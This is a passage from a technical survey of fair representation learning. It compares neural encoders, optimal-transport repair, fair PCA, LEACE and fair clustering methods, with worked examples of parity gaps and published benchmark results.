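Here β controls general compression and λ controls the removal of S. All the networks train together to reduce this loss. Because q(z) is hard to calculate, Moyer and colleagues approximated the KL term by comparing each person's distribution of Z with those of others in the batch. The constant H(X | S) does not affect training, but its value is unknown, so the loss does not give a numerical limit on the information left in Z.

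They compared three encoders on Adult by training new probes to recover sex from Z. Xie and colleagues' 2017 method uses an adversary.

| Method | Accuracy in predicting income | Probe's accuracy in recovering sex | Some decision has a parity gap of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger class | 0.752 | 0.675 | 0 |
| Louizos and colleagues | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.63 |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.831 | 0.888 | 0.65 |
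| Moyer and colleagues | 0.842 | 0.776 | 0.31 |

The last column is calculated from the probe's accuracy. Suppose a bank approves exactly the people whom the probe assigns to the larger sex, which makes up 67.5% of the test set. The bank's parity gap equals the probe's accuracy for one sex plus its accuracy for the other, minus 1. For a given overall accuracy, the gap is smallest when the probe makes no mistakes about the larger group. For Moyer and colleagues' encoder, this minimum is (0.776 − 0.675) / 0.325, or 0.31. The information penalty removed more information about sex than the other methods did, with no loss of accuracy compared with Louizos and colleagues' encoder, but the representation was still far from independent of sex.

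Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low probe accuracy that Xie and colleagues had reported. The adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted S poorly, but a new adversary trained afterwards predicted it easily. Moyer and colleagues could reproduce the figure from Louizos and colleagues, which came from a linear probe. On a German credit data set with only 1,000 people, the methods performed about equally.

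Gupta and colleagues, in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, started from the same identity but dropped the decoder. Rebuilding records requires a good model of the data and preserves many details that no prediction needs. Their encoder is trained to maximise

I(Y; Z | S) − β·[I(Z; X) − λ·I(Z; X | S)].

A classifier that receives both Z and S estimates the first term. Conditioning on S matters because S helps to predict Y when base rates differ, so rewarding Z simply for predicting Y would favor encoders that retain S. The second term is again a KL penalty, this time against a standard normal distribution.

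The last term is contrastive. A matching network receives a person's record and has to pick out that person's Z from a set of Zs that all come from the same group. Knowing the group does not help with this, so storing it in Z does not improve the term. Training computes all three terms on each batch and adjusts the encoder, the classifier and the matching network together.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional first term can reward a Z that predicts Y only in combination with S. The marks that meant repayment in one group and default in the other are an example. A neutral downstream model could not use that information.

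They also found that setting λ to 2 worked better in practice than setting it to 1. With λ at 1, the expression in brackets equals I(Z; S), so an upper bound on it limits the parity gap. With λ at 2, the expression equals I(Z; S) − I(Z; X | S), which can be low even if Z reveals a lot about S. An upper bound on it therefore doesn't give the theorem's guarantee, and a data owner who wanted that guarantee would have to estimate I(Z; S) separately.

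A data owner can explore different levels of parity with little extra training. Gupta and colleagues trained one encoder, then changed β in small steps and retrained briefly after each change. Covering 30 settings this way took 780 passes through the data, compared with 6,000 when they trained each encoder from scratch.

*FairNVT* (2026) reduces information about S more directly, by adding random noise to the part of an image classifier's embedding that carries it. If independent noise replaced that part, and the rest of the embedding were independent of S, the result would be independent of S. FairNVT adds noise to the sensitive part rather than replacing it, so this guarantee does not apply exactly.

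### How the approaches compare

Gupta and colleagues compared their encoder with five others on Adult and on health records. The five were Moyer and colleagues' method; Madras and colleagues' method; Song and colleagues' (2019) combination of an information penalty and an adversary; and two adversarial methods, one by Roy and Boddeti (2019) and the other, adversarial forgetting, by Jaiswal and colleagues (2020). For each method, they trained encoders at many settings and recorded the accuracy and the largest parity gap of classifiers fitted to the output. The scores in the table summarise the whole trade-off between accuracy and parity, and the maximum score is 1.

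| Method | Adult | Health records |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| Madras and colleagues | 0.155 | not applicable |
| Roy and Boddeti | 0.144 | 0 |
| Adversarial forgetting | 0.087 | 0.156 |

Madras and colleagues' method handles only two groups, and the health data had nine age bands. The purely adversarial methods did worst on both data sets. This was partly because rescaling Z, a routine step before fitting the classifier, revealed information about S that their adversaries had missed. Gupta and colleagues designed both the test and the winning method, so the ranking needs support from other researchers.

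Two comparisons from 2024 give reasons for caution about the whole field. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) tested eight methods, including prototypes and the variational fair autoencoder, on six data sets. It distinguishes fixed encoders, which always give the same output for the same input, from random encoders, which add randomness. A fixed encoder that gives every person a different Z has not removed anything in principle, since someone with enough data could work out which values belong to which group. By this reasoning, models should be able to recover S accurately from the output of fixed encoders, while random encoders can at least in theory remove it.

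*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) tested five methods, including those of Moyer et al. and Gupta et al., on labels the encoders had not seen in training. All five performed reasonably well on the label used for training. On health data, however, classifiers for labels weakly related to that one sometimes had larger parity gaps than a classifier trained with no fairness measure. The best method also depended on the task, so a score on one label, like those in the table above, is a poor basis for choosing an encoder that many banks will use.

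Researchers still use the older methods as benchmarks. *FairContrast* (2025) compares its contrastive method for tabular data with Gupta and colleagues' encoder, Moyer and colleagues' encoder and adversarial forgetting.

### An encoder that needs no fitting for each task

All of these methods require the data owner to train a new encoder for each data set and each sensitive attribute. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, August 2026) presented FairTFM, a model that avoids this step. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. The user gives it some labelled rows as context, and it predicts the labels of new rows without further training.

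Kenfack and colleagues trained FairTFM on 300,000 artificial tables, each with 150 rows. For each table, the procedure picks one feature at random to serve as S, removes it from the other features, and divides it into categories if it is continuous. The network sees S and Y for the context rows but not for the rows it has to predict. From its embedding of each of those rows, one output predicts Y and another predicts S. The loss is

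L = cross-entropy for Y + λ·cross-entropy for S.

The output that predicts S is an adversary, trained to reduce its prediction error. A gradient reversal layer multiplies the gradient from this output by −1 before it reaches the shared network, so the shared network changes in the direction that makes S harder to predict. The output and the shared network therefore train in a single step, and there is no need to fit a separate adversary for each table. A larger λ puts more weight on making S hard to predict.

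A bank could give FairTFM data on past applicants, with sex marked as the sensitive attribute, and get embeddings of new applicants in one pass without supplying their sex. Kenfack and colleagues tested the model on 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, one for each combination of five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes and eight US states. The table shows average results and includes TabPFNv2.5, an ordinary tabular foundation model, and FairPFN, an earlier tabular foundation model trained for a causal definition of fairness.

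| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 | 0.770 | 0.121 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.077 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.059 |
| FairPFN | 0.690 | 0.043 |

At its strongest setting, FairTFM halved the parity gap but lowered accuracy by eight percentage points. FairPFN had a smaller gap at almost the same accuracy, although it was worse at ranking people by their probability of a positive label. FairPFN also has only one level of fairness, whereas FairTFM has versions for several. Some versions of FairTFM from earlier in training were better than the final ones and gave better trade-offs than FairPFN, but choosing among them would require validation data.

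FairTFM's embeddings also worked well as inputs to other models. On income data from Alabama with sex as S, decision-tree models trained on these embeddings had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than models trained on the output of a standard implementation of Zemel and colleagues' method. Probes trained to predict S from the original features scored 0.783 on average across sex, race and age, where 0.5 is guessing. They scored 0.746 on embeddings from a similar model without the fairness training, and 0.542 on FairTFM's embeddings with λ at 25.

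However, Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one in which Z is independent of S *given Y*. This condition leads to equalized odds, and it does not give statistical parity when base rates differ. If Z satisfies it, a neutral bank has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in both groups. A group with base rate b then has an approval rate of b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR, so

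parity gap = |b_A − b_B| · |TPR − FPR|.

In the loan example, the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4. A bank with a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.15 would approve 51% of A and 39% of B, a gap of 0.12. The gap disappears only if the bank approves people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay. Ni and Huo prove a related result for representations that approximately satisfy a kernel version of the conditional criterion. The more accurately such a representation predicts Y, the larger the parity gap must be for some decision based on it.

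FairTFM's training does not quite match this definition. The output that predicts a person's S does not receive that person's true label, so a perfect result would make Z independent of S without conditioning on Y, which would give parity. The probe score of 0.542 shows that training came close to this independence on the Alabama data but did not reach it.

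## How do transport and projection methods equalise the groups?

Transport and projection methods use the groups' distributions to calculate a transformation, whereas neural encoders learn to hide S by gradually reducing a loss. Transport moves the groups' data until the distributions coincide, which in principle gives the full parity guarantee. Projection removes only differences between the groups' averages. It is faster and does not require knowing a new applicant's group, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

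### Repairing a score by rank

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed replacing each value with the value at the same rank in a distribution that all groups share. Let F_s(x) be the share of group s with a value of at most x, and let Q(u) be the value at rank u in the common distribution. The repaired value is

x̄ = Q(F_s(x)).

Suppose exam scores in group A follow a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, written N(60, 10²), and scores in group B follow N(50, 5²). If both groups have equal weight, averaging their scores at each rank gives the common distribution N(55, 7.5²). A score of 70 in A and a score of 55 in B are each one standard deviation above their group's mean, so they have the same rank and both become 62.5.

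Before the repair, a cut-off of 60 admits 50% of group A and 2% of group B. After the repair, the same cut-off admits 25% of each group. Every other cut-off also satisfies parity, because the repaired score is independent of S.

The repair preserves the order of people within each group but can reverse the order of people from different groups. For example, a score of 64 in group A becomes 58, while a score of 54 in group B becomes 61. Whether this reversal is a correction again depends on how much one trusts the exam.

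Feldman and colleagues use the median of the groups' values at each rank instead of the average. With two groups the median and the average are the same, but with three groups whose values at some rank are 40, 50 and 90, the median is 50 and the average is 60. They compare their approach to a Texas law that admits the top tenth of every high-school class to the state university. That law ranks students within their school instead of within their race.

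The method works only on features with a natural order. Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered features from their experiments, so a lender using the method would have to leave out a feature like occupation. If many people share a value, exact independence also requires breaking ties at random.

### Transport to a barycenter

Repair by rank is a special case of optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. If the cost of moving a person is the squared distance, the lowest possible average cost is the squared Wasserstein distance, W². For two normal distributions on a line,

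W² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²,

which is 10² + 5² = 125 for the two groups' exam scores.

A Wasserstein barycenter is a kind of average of several distributions. It is the distribution ν that minimises

Σ π_s · W²(μ_s, ν),

where μ_s is the distribution in group s and π_s is the group's weight. For a single feature, the barycenter averages the groups' values at each rank, so in the example it is N(55, 7.5²). Each group's squared distance from it is 5² + 2.5² = 31.25.

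The weights determine the distribution that both groups are moved to. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the barycenter is N(56, 8²). With all the weight on A, it is A's own distribution, so only B moves. This is similar to Dwork and colleagues' fair affirmative action, which matches members of the protected group with counterparts in the majority. If the groups are equal in size, moving only B gives an average squared distance of 62.5, because half the people move an average squared distance of 125. Moving both groups to the equal-weight barycenter gives 31.25.

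### Why repairing each feature separately is not enough

Feldman and colleagues repair each feature of a record separately, which can leave information about S in the combination of features. Suppose that after the repair, income and savings each follow N(0, 1) in both groups and are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.8 in group A and 0 in group B. A bank that approves people who are above average on both features approves about 40% of A and 25% of B, even though each feature alone is independent of S.

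Further repair of the same kind cannot help because it preserves each person's rank on each feature within their group. If people in group A with high incomes also tend to have high savings, they still will afterwards.

The general form of transport avoids this problem by treating a whole record as one point. It moves the points of both groups to a common barycenter, so that the features have the same joint distribution in both groups. The barycenter is hard to compute because records with several features have no single ranking and there is usually no simple formula for it.

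### Partial repair

A data owner who finds full repair too costly can move each value only part of the way. In the version that Feldman and colleagues call geometric repair, the new value is

(1 − λ)·x + λ·x̄,

where λ runs from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair). The table shows the effect on the exam scores with a cut-off of 60.

| λ | Scores in A | Scores in B | A admitted | B admitted | Parity gap |
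|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N(60, 10²) | N(50, 5²) | 50% | 2% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | N(57.5, 8.75²) | N(52.5, 6.25²) | 39% | 12% | 0.27 |
| 1 | N(55, 7.5²) | N(55, 7.5²) | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The loss of accuracy varies greatly between data sets. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the label. On Adult, with gender as S, full repair reduced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data set, with age as S, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Repairing Adult for gender and race together reduced accuracy about as much as the more damaging of the two repairs alone. Some partial repairs overcorrected, so that a larger share of the minority than of the majority received the favourable outcome.

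Partial repair can also leave a large parity gap even when the groups' scores are close, which these averages do not show. Suppose everyone in A scores 60 and everyone in B scores 50. With λ = 0.99, the scores become 55.05 and 54.95. The Wasserstein distance between the groups has shrunk by 99%, but a bank with a cut-off of 55 still approves everyone in A and no one in B. The largest possible parity gap depends on the total variation distance, which is still 1.

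### How much squared error parity adds

Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, used barycenters to calculate what parity costs when the aim is to predict a number. Let f*(X, S) be the best possible prediction of Y from X and S, let μ_s be the distribution of those predictions in group s, and let ν be their barycenter. The smallest average squared error of any prediction that satisfies parity is

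E[(Y − f*)²] + Σ π_s · W²(μ_s, ν).

The first term is the ordinary prediction error, which would exist even without a fairness requirement. The second is the error added by moving the groups together.

The proof has three steps:

1. The squared error of any prediction f equals the error of f* plus the average squared distance between f and f*.
2. If f satisfies parity, it has the same distribution in every group. Turning f* into f within group s therefore costs at least the squared Wasserstein distance from μ_s to that common distribution.
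3. The barycenter is the common distribution that minimises the total cost, and moving each group's predictions there by optimal transport achieves the minimum.

Suppose the exam scores are the best predictions of students' final marks, and their average squared error is 100. Parity raises that to 131.25, so the typical error (its square root) rises from 10 to about 11.5. Yes-or-no decisions have a different lower bound, which depends on the groups' base rates.

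Partial repair adds relatively little error at first. Moving every prediction a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value adds λ² × 31.25 to the squared error, so going halfway halves the Wasserstein distance between the groups but adds only 7.8. Xu and Strohmer proved that no method achieves a lower squared error for the same remaining disparity, when disparity is measured by the Wasserstein distance averaged over pairs of groups.

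### From predictions to representations

The decomposition describes predictions of one known label. A data owner who serves many banks has to transform X itself. Xu and Strohmer propose moving each group's records to the groups' barycenter. Anyone who knows S can reverse this step. For example, a repaired score of 62.5 was originally 70 if the student is in A and 55 if in B. The parity guarantee therefore still requires a neutral model.

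Xu and Strohmer also state that the barycenter version of X contains all the information in any other version that is independent of S, but this is not true in general. Suppose a feature follows N(0, 1) in both groups, but high values predict success in A and low values predict it equally well in B. Transport leaves the feature unchanged, so if the groups are the same size, a neutral model cannot use it to predict success. If an encoder reversed the feature's sign in group B, the result would still be independent of S, and high values would predict success in both groups.

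To avoid the difficult calculation of a barycenter for many features, Xu and Strohmer match only the groups' means and covariances. Let m_s and C_s be the mean and covariance matrix of group s, and let m be the overall mean. Each record x becomes

m + T_s(x − m_s), with T_s = C_s^(−1/2) · (C_s^(1/2) · C · C_s^(1/2))^(1/2) · C_s^(−1/2).

The common covariance C comes from a short iterative calculation. For the exam scores, the transformation maps a score x to 55 + 0.75(x − 60) in group A and to 55 + 1.5(x − 50) in group B. Xu and Strohmer also transform the training labels to limit what a model that sees S could learn from them. Parity for neutral models does not require this step.

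The method reaches the true barycenter when one group's distribution is a stretched and shifted version of the other's, as when both are normal. In other cases it can miss large differences. Suppose half of A scores 50 and half scores 60, while B follows N(55, 5²). The groups already have the same mean and standard deviation, so the method changes nothing. Yet a cut-off of 59 admits 50% of A and only 21% of B.

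The approximation makes the method fast. On records of about 20,000 law students, with grades as the outcome and race as S, it took 0.8 seconds, while a method by Chzhen and colleagues that moves a model's predictions to their exact barycenter took over 6,000. The approximation did slightly better with linear regression and slightly worse with a neural network. Xu and Strohmer suggest that the exact method may sometimes overfit the training data. These models were trained for accuracy, though, and a bank trying to discriminate could look for differences that remain after matching means and covariances.

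Newer software makes more exact barycenters practical for large data sets. In *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025) start with random points and move them towards the barycenter in steps, each using a small sample of every group's data. Their method was 2 to 50 times faster than earlier solvers that work on complete data sets. It produces points from the barycenter, so a data owner would still have to match each applicant to one of them.

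*Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters Through Flow Matching* (Montesuma, 2026) trains a single neural network that moves records from any group to the barycenter for any choice of weights. A data owner could therefore change how far each group moves without retraining. The network had the best average rank among 15 competing methods on ten benchmarks for domain adaptation, the task of making a model work on data from a new source. That result shows that the solver is useful, but a trained network only approximates the barycenter, and the accuracy of that approximation limits the parity guarantee.

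### Projecting away the difference in means

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses records with many features by keeping only the few directions along which the data vary most. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the groups have equal means in every remaining direction.

Suppose A's average exceeds B's by 0.3 for income and 0.4 for savings, both on standardised scales. The combination 0.8 × income − 0.6 × savings has the same average in both groups, because 0.8 × 0.3 equals 0.6 × 0.4. Fair PCA finds all such combinations and then applies ordinary PCA within them. With two groups, this removes one dimension. The method needs no iterative training, and on artificial data with 800 features it took less than half a second. An earlier method for fair PCA took more than 2,000 seconds with only 100 features.

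*LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, also equalises the means but keeps the data in their original format. Of all the transformations that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift, it achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the data. Let δ be the difference between the groups' means, and let m and C be the mean and covariance of the whole population. For two groups, the formula in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) simplifies to

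r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀC⁻¹(x − m)] / [δᵀC⁻¹δ].

The fraction's values at the two group means differ by exactly 1, so the formula subtracts the whole difference δ. If the groups differ in average income but not in average savings, the formula leaves savings unchanged and replaces each person's income with the income that a linear regression would predict from their savings. The new income column therefore adds no information to the savings column.

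### Why equal means defeat linear predictors

Let g(z) = w·z + b be any linear score for predicting S from Z. If Z has the same mean in both groups, then g(Z) has the same mean, c, in both groups.

For any convex measure of prediction error, such as the squared error of linear regression or the cross-entropy of logistic regression, Jensen's inequality implies that the average error over a group is at least the error at the group's average score. In each group, g therefore does no better than giving everyone the score c. So no linear predictor of Z can beat a constant score, which contains no information about Z. Researchers call this property linear guardedness.

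The result concerns the score's prediction error, not the effect of applying a bank's cut-off to it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can help to rank members of one group above members of the other even when the means are equal. If a data owner shifts the exam scores so that both groups have mean 55, but leaves standard deviations of 10 in A and 5 in B, a cut-off of 60 admits 31% of A and 16% of B.

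A non-linear predictor can do better. In this example, scores far from 55 are more common in A. A rule that guesses A for everyone more than 6.8 points from 55, and B for everyone else, is right for 50% of A and 83% of B. With ten independent features like this one, a rule based on the sum of the squared deviations is right for about 93% of people, averaged over the two groups. Linear and logistic regression would still do no better than a constant guess.

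If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, equal means make the distributions identical, so fair PCA gives full independence. Kleindessner and colleagues' results on the Adult dataset show what can happen otherwise. The researchers reduced the data to ten dimensions and trained two classifiers to predict income, one linear and one that allows curved boundaries.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: parity gap | Non-linear: accuracy | Non-linear: parity gap |
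|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 82.7% | 0.18 | 93.6% | 0.16 |
| Fair PCA | 81.3% | 0.04 | 93.4% | 0.16 |
| Fair PCA with closer covariances | 75.1% | 0.00 | 86.9% | 0.09 |
| Fair kernel PCA | 78.3% | 0.02 | 79.9% | 0.04 |

Fair PCA reduced the linear classifier's gap by more than three quarters but did not reduce the non-linear classifier's gap. The third row shows a variant that also brings the groups' covariances closer together. It reduced the non-linear classifier's gap. The linear classifier's gap was zero, but its accuracy of 75.1% is the same as that of predicting a low income for everyone, which always gives a gap of zero. Fair kernel PCA, which equalises means after a non-linear transformation of the data, had small gaps with both classifiers but lowered the non-linear one's accuracy by almost 14 percentage points.

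Kleindessner and colleagues also offer a form of partial repair, in which the data owner adds a scaled-down copy of the ordinary PCA output to the fair one. Models that penalise large weights will mostly ignore the copy, but it still contains everything that ordinary PCA kept, and a bank could scale it up again.

Linear guardedness also matters when interpreting the evidence for repair by rank. Feldman and colleagues tested whether logistic regression, a linear support vector machine or naive Bayes could still predict S. After full repair, every feature has the same mean in each group, so the two linear methods cannot beat a constant guess. Naive Bayes models each feature separately, so it cannot detect differences in how features combine. None of the three could have detected joint dependence of the kind in the income and savings example.

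### Which methods need to know an applicant's group

All of these methods need S for the people whose data the owner uses to calculate the transformation, but only some also need it for each new applicant.

| Method | What it equalises | Needs S for new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Repair by rank | Each feature separately | Yes |
| Transport to a barycenter | The whole distribution | Yes |
| Xu and Strohmer's approximation | Means and covariances | Yes |
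| Fair PCA | Means | No |
| LEACE | Means | No |
| Oracle LEACE | Means | Yes |

*LEACE* (2023) includes a variant called Oracle LEACE, which subtracts the mean of a person's own group from their features and adds the overall mean. It changes the data less than the standard version because it does not have to infer anything about the group from the person's other features.

Knowing S matters most when there are few features. If the exam score is the only feature, LEACE gives every student the same score, and fair PCA has no direction left to keep. Transport preserves the full ranking within each group, but it has to treat a score of 55 differently depending on the student's group. This invites the legal objections to different treatment, even if the bank or university that receives the result never sees S.

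## What does the guarantee mean for clustering?

Clustering algorithms group people by similarity, without predicting labels. A bank might use one to divide its customers into market segments, and an employer with thousands of applications might cluster them and read one from each cluster. The most common method, k-means, assigns each person to the nearest of k centres. It chooses the centres to minimise the clustering cost, which is the sum of squared distances between people and their assigned centres.

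Statistical parity for clustering means that every cluster contains the groups in the same proportions as the whole population. *Attraction-Repulsion Clustering with Applications to Fairness* (Del Barrio, Inouzhe and Loubes, 2019) describes this as demographic parity adapted to clustering. In the loan example, every cluster would be 60% A and 40% B. A lender that made one decision per cluster would then approve the same share of both groups.

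*Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2017) introduced balance, the usual measure of how close a clustering comes to parity. If a cluster has a members from A and b from B, its balance is the smaller of a/b and b/a. The balance of a clustering is that of its least balanced cluster. It cannot exceed the balance of the whole data set, which here is 400/600 = 0.67. A clustering that reaches 0.67 satisfies parity exactly, because no cluster can then be more than 60% A and the clusters must average 60%, so every cluster is exactly 60% A.

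Lower balance values allow a parity gap. Suppose one cluster has 520 people from A and 260 from B, and another has 80 from A and 140 from B. The clustering has a balance of 0.5, but a lender that approves only the first cluster approves 87% of A and 65% of B.

An algorithm that never sees S can do much worse. If the two districts in the earlier town example are far apart and a bank runs k-means on home addresses with k = 2, the clusters will be the districts. The northern one has 450 people from A and 100 from B, a balance of 0.22, so if the bank offers its best rate there, it reaches 75% of A and 25% of B. Del Barrio and colleagues ran k-means on artificial data that they built to be heavily biased. One group made up half of all the points, but 3% of one cluster and 99% of the other. Chierichetti and colleagues ran ordinary algorithms on samples of medical, banking and census data. In four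 of their six tests, larger values of k produced at least one cluster with members of only one group.

### Clusters computed from a fair representation

The general parity theorem covers a rule that is fixed before an applicant arrives. A clustering algorithm uses everyone's data to assign each person to a cluster, so the proof for clustering has to cover everyone at once.

Let person i have the representation Zᵢ and the group Sᵢ. Assume that the n pairs (Zᵢ, Sᵢ) are independent draws from one population, and that Z is independent of S in that population. Then

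P(Z₁, …, Zₙ, S₁, …, Sₙ) = Π P(Zᵢ, Sᵢ) = Π P(Zᵢ) · Π P(Sᵢ).

Different people's data are independent, and each person's Z is independent of their S, so the whole list of Z values is independent of the whole list of S values. The clustering depends only on the Z values and perhaps on random starting points, so it is also independent of the list of S values. This holds even for the people whose data was used to form the clusters, because there are no labels to memorise.

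An encoder trained on the same n people can break the first assumption, because each person's Z then depends partly on other people's groups. A data owner who wants the guarantee should train the encoder on different people.

Under independence, B's share can still vary by chance from cluster to cluster. Given the clustering, each member of a cluster belongs to B with probability 0.4, as if by an independent draw. In a cluster of m people, B's share therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / m), which is about 7 percentage points for 50 people and 2 points for 500. A share of 33% or 47% in a cluster of 50 is unremarkable.

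Balance exaggerates this chance variation because it depends on the worst cluster. Among 20 clusters of 50 people, the lowest share of B is typically about 27%, which gives a balance of 0.37 even though Z contains no information about S. An auditor who sees a low balance across many small clusters should compare it with the balance that chance alone would produce.

The lender can also use labels after clustering, for example by approving the clusters whose members repaid most often in the past. When base rates differ, a cluster that happens to contain more of A will tend to have a better record, so the lender's choice will slightly favour A among the people who were clustered. This effect does not extend to new applicants whom the lender assigns to the same clusters.

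### Fairlets

Chierichetti and colleagues constrain the clusters directly. They first divide the data into fairlets, which are very small sets of people that already have the required balance, and then keep each fairlet together. Consider six people, with incomes in thousands of 30, 50 and 54 in group A and 28, 32 and 52 in group B. Ordinary clustering with k = 2 gives {28, 30, 32} and {50, 52, 54}, so A makes up one third of one cluster and two thirds of the other. The fairlet method works as follows:

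1. Pair each member of A with a member of B so that the total distance is as small as possible. The pairs are 30 with 28, 50 with 32, and 54 with 52.
2. Choose one member of each pair to represent it, say 28, 32 and 52.
3. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the representatives. It joins 28 and 32 and leaves 52 alone.
4. Put everyone in the same cluster as their representative. The clusters are {28, 30, 32, 50} and {52, 54}.

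Each cluster is now half A and half B. But the person who earns 50 is in a cluster with people who earn about 30, although 52 and 54 are much closer. The sum of distances to the centres, which a variant called k-median minimises, rises from 8 to 26.

A cluster made of whole fairlets is at least as balanced as its least balanced fairlet. The guarantee therefore holds exactly for the people in the sample, but it does not cover new applicants, who belong to no fairlet. When the groups are equal in size and every fairlet is a pair, the representatives' records are a fair representation of the sample, because each record stands for one person from each group. In the example, repairing incomes by rank would match the same people.

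When the groups differ in size, each fairlet can contain one member of one group and up to t members of the other, which ensures a balance of at least 1/t. Chierichetti and colleagues find such fairlets by solving a network flow problem. They prove that finding the best fairlets is NP-hard when t is 3 or more, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

They also limit the total k-median cost, because a person's distance to the final centre is at most the distance to their representative plus the representative's distance to the centre. For groups of equal size, the total is therefore at most about 3.73 times that of the best perfectly balanced clustering. It can still be far higher than the k-median cost of ordinary clustering.

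*Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann, 2026) measured that difference on about 40,000 records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, with marital status as S. It compared ordinary k-means with a faster version of fairlets by Backurs and colleagues and with a new method of its own. The new method alternates between assigning everyone to centres, so as to minimise the clustering objective while keeping the required balance, and moving each centre to the average of its members. Both fair methods had to reach a balance of about 0.47, close to the maximum for these data.

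| Clusters | Ordinary k-means: balance | Ordinary k-means: cost | Fairlets: cost | New method: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 2,396 | 2,426 | 2,397 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1,326 | 1,831 | 1,389 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 824 | 1,525 | 951 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 678 | 1,488 | 810 |

With 15 clusters, fairlets more than doubled the clustering objective (lower is better), while the new method raised it by 19%. Much of the increase with fairlets was therefore due to the fairlets themselves rather than to the parity requirement.

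How much balance raises the clustering cost depends partly on how much the groups differ. Mantuano and colleagues also clustered two artificial sets of 21 points, each with three groups of equal size. Perfect balance with three clusters raised the cost by 1% when all the groups came from the same distribution, and more than tripled it when each group had its own distribution.

Other recent work starts from a finished clustering and changes it as little as possible. *Towards Fair Representation* (2025) does this for two groups by moving surplus members between clusters, and proves that the total change is within a constant factor of the minimum. *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (2025) extends the approach by repeatedly merging groups into larger blocks. Its bound grows about sevenfold each time the number of groups doubles, so it guarantees little when there are many groups.

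### Deep fair clustering

Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows, so fairlets work badly on photographs. In 2020, Li, Zhao and Liu, in *Deep Fair Clustering for Visual Learning*, trained an encoder and the cluster centres together. The encoder turns an image into Z, and the distances from Z to the centres give the probabilities that the image belongs to each cluster. Training combines three aims:

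- An adversary tries to guess S from these probabilities, and the encoder tries to make it fail.
- Within each group, images that belong together when the algorithm clusters that group alone should stay together.
- A further penalty favours confident assignments and discourages very large clusters.

One test used 2,000 photographs of faces, half with glasses and half without, where S was whether the person wore glasses. Deep fair clustering divided them into two clusters with a balance of 0.986, and the clusters matched the people's gender 72% of the time. The fairlet method of Backurs and colleagues had perfect balance but matched gender 63% of the time. On images of 31 kinds of object, fairlets again had the best possible balance, but their clusters matched the true categories 9% of the time, compared with 69% for deep fair clustering.

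Li and colleagues then trained a classifier to recover S from Z. On the faces, its training accuracy was 92%, compared with 98% for an ordinary representation, and they took the drop as a sign that the encoder had filtered out sensitive information. But with two equal groups, 92% accuracy means that some rule based on Z has a parity gap of about 0.84 on those photographs, even though the clusters are almost perfectly balanced. The adversary received only the cluster probabilities, so the encoder did not have to remove S from the rest of Z.

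For example, suppose Z consists of a person's income rank within their own group, from 0 to 100, and a second number that is 0 for A and 1 for B. The second number barely affects distances, so k-means with two clusters splits people at about rank 50, and each cluster has the right share of both groups. A bank that looks only at the second number can still approve everyone in A and no one in B.

Zhang (2024), in *From Discrete to Continuous*, makes this point in terms of mutual information. If C is a person's cluster, then I(C; S) ≤ I(Z; S), so removing S from Z also removes it from the clusters, but the reverse need not hold. Zhang's encoder is therefore trained to maximise

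I(Z; X) + α · I(Z; C) − β · I(Z; S).

These terms keep Z informative, form compact clusters, and remove information about S from Z as a whole. A second network that predicts S from Z estimates the last term, but this estimate is not a strict upper bound.

The method also handles continuous attributes. On US census data, S was the proportion of women in each small area. The dependence between clusters and S, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.004, compared with 0.098 for Li and colleagues' method and 0.048 for a later one, both of which had to split S into two categories. Zhang then froze each encoder and trained classifiers on 128 labelled images of digits. The new representation gave the highest accuracy and the smallest parity gap. On the images of 31 kinds of object, however, its clusters matched the true categories only 64% of the time, compared with 69% for Li and colleagues' method.

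### Are equal shares the right aim?

Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian (2020), in *Fair Clustering via Equitable Group Representations*, object that keeping each group's share the same in every cluster can harm a minority. Suppose 60% of voters support one party and 40% another, and an algorithm draws ten electoral districts. If every district has the same 60/40 split, the larger party wins all ten. This form of gerrymandering is called cracking.

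They argue that clusters often exist so that a centre can serve or represent the people around it, in which case fairness concerns how far each group is from its centres. They therefore choose the centres that make the largest average distance for any group as small as possible. In a sample of 50 married and 250 single bank customers, ordinary clustering gave average distances of 948 and 665. One of their algorithms changed these to about 750 and 740.

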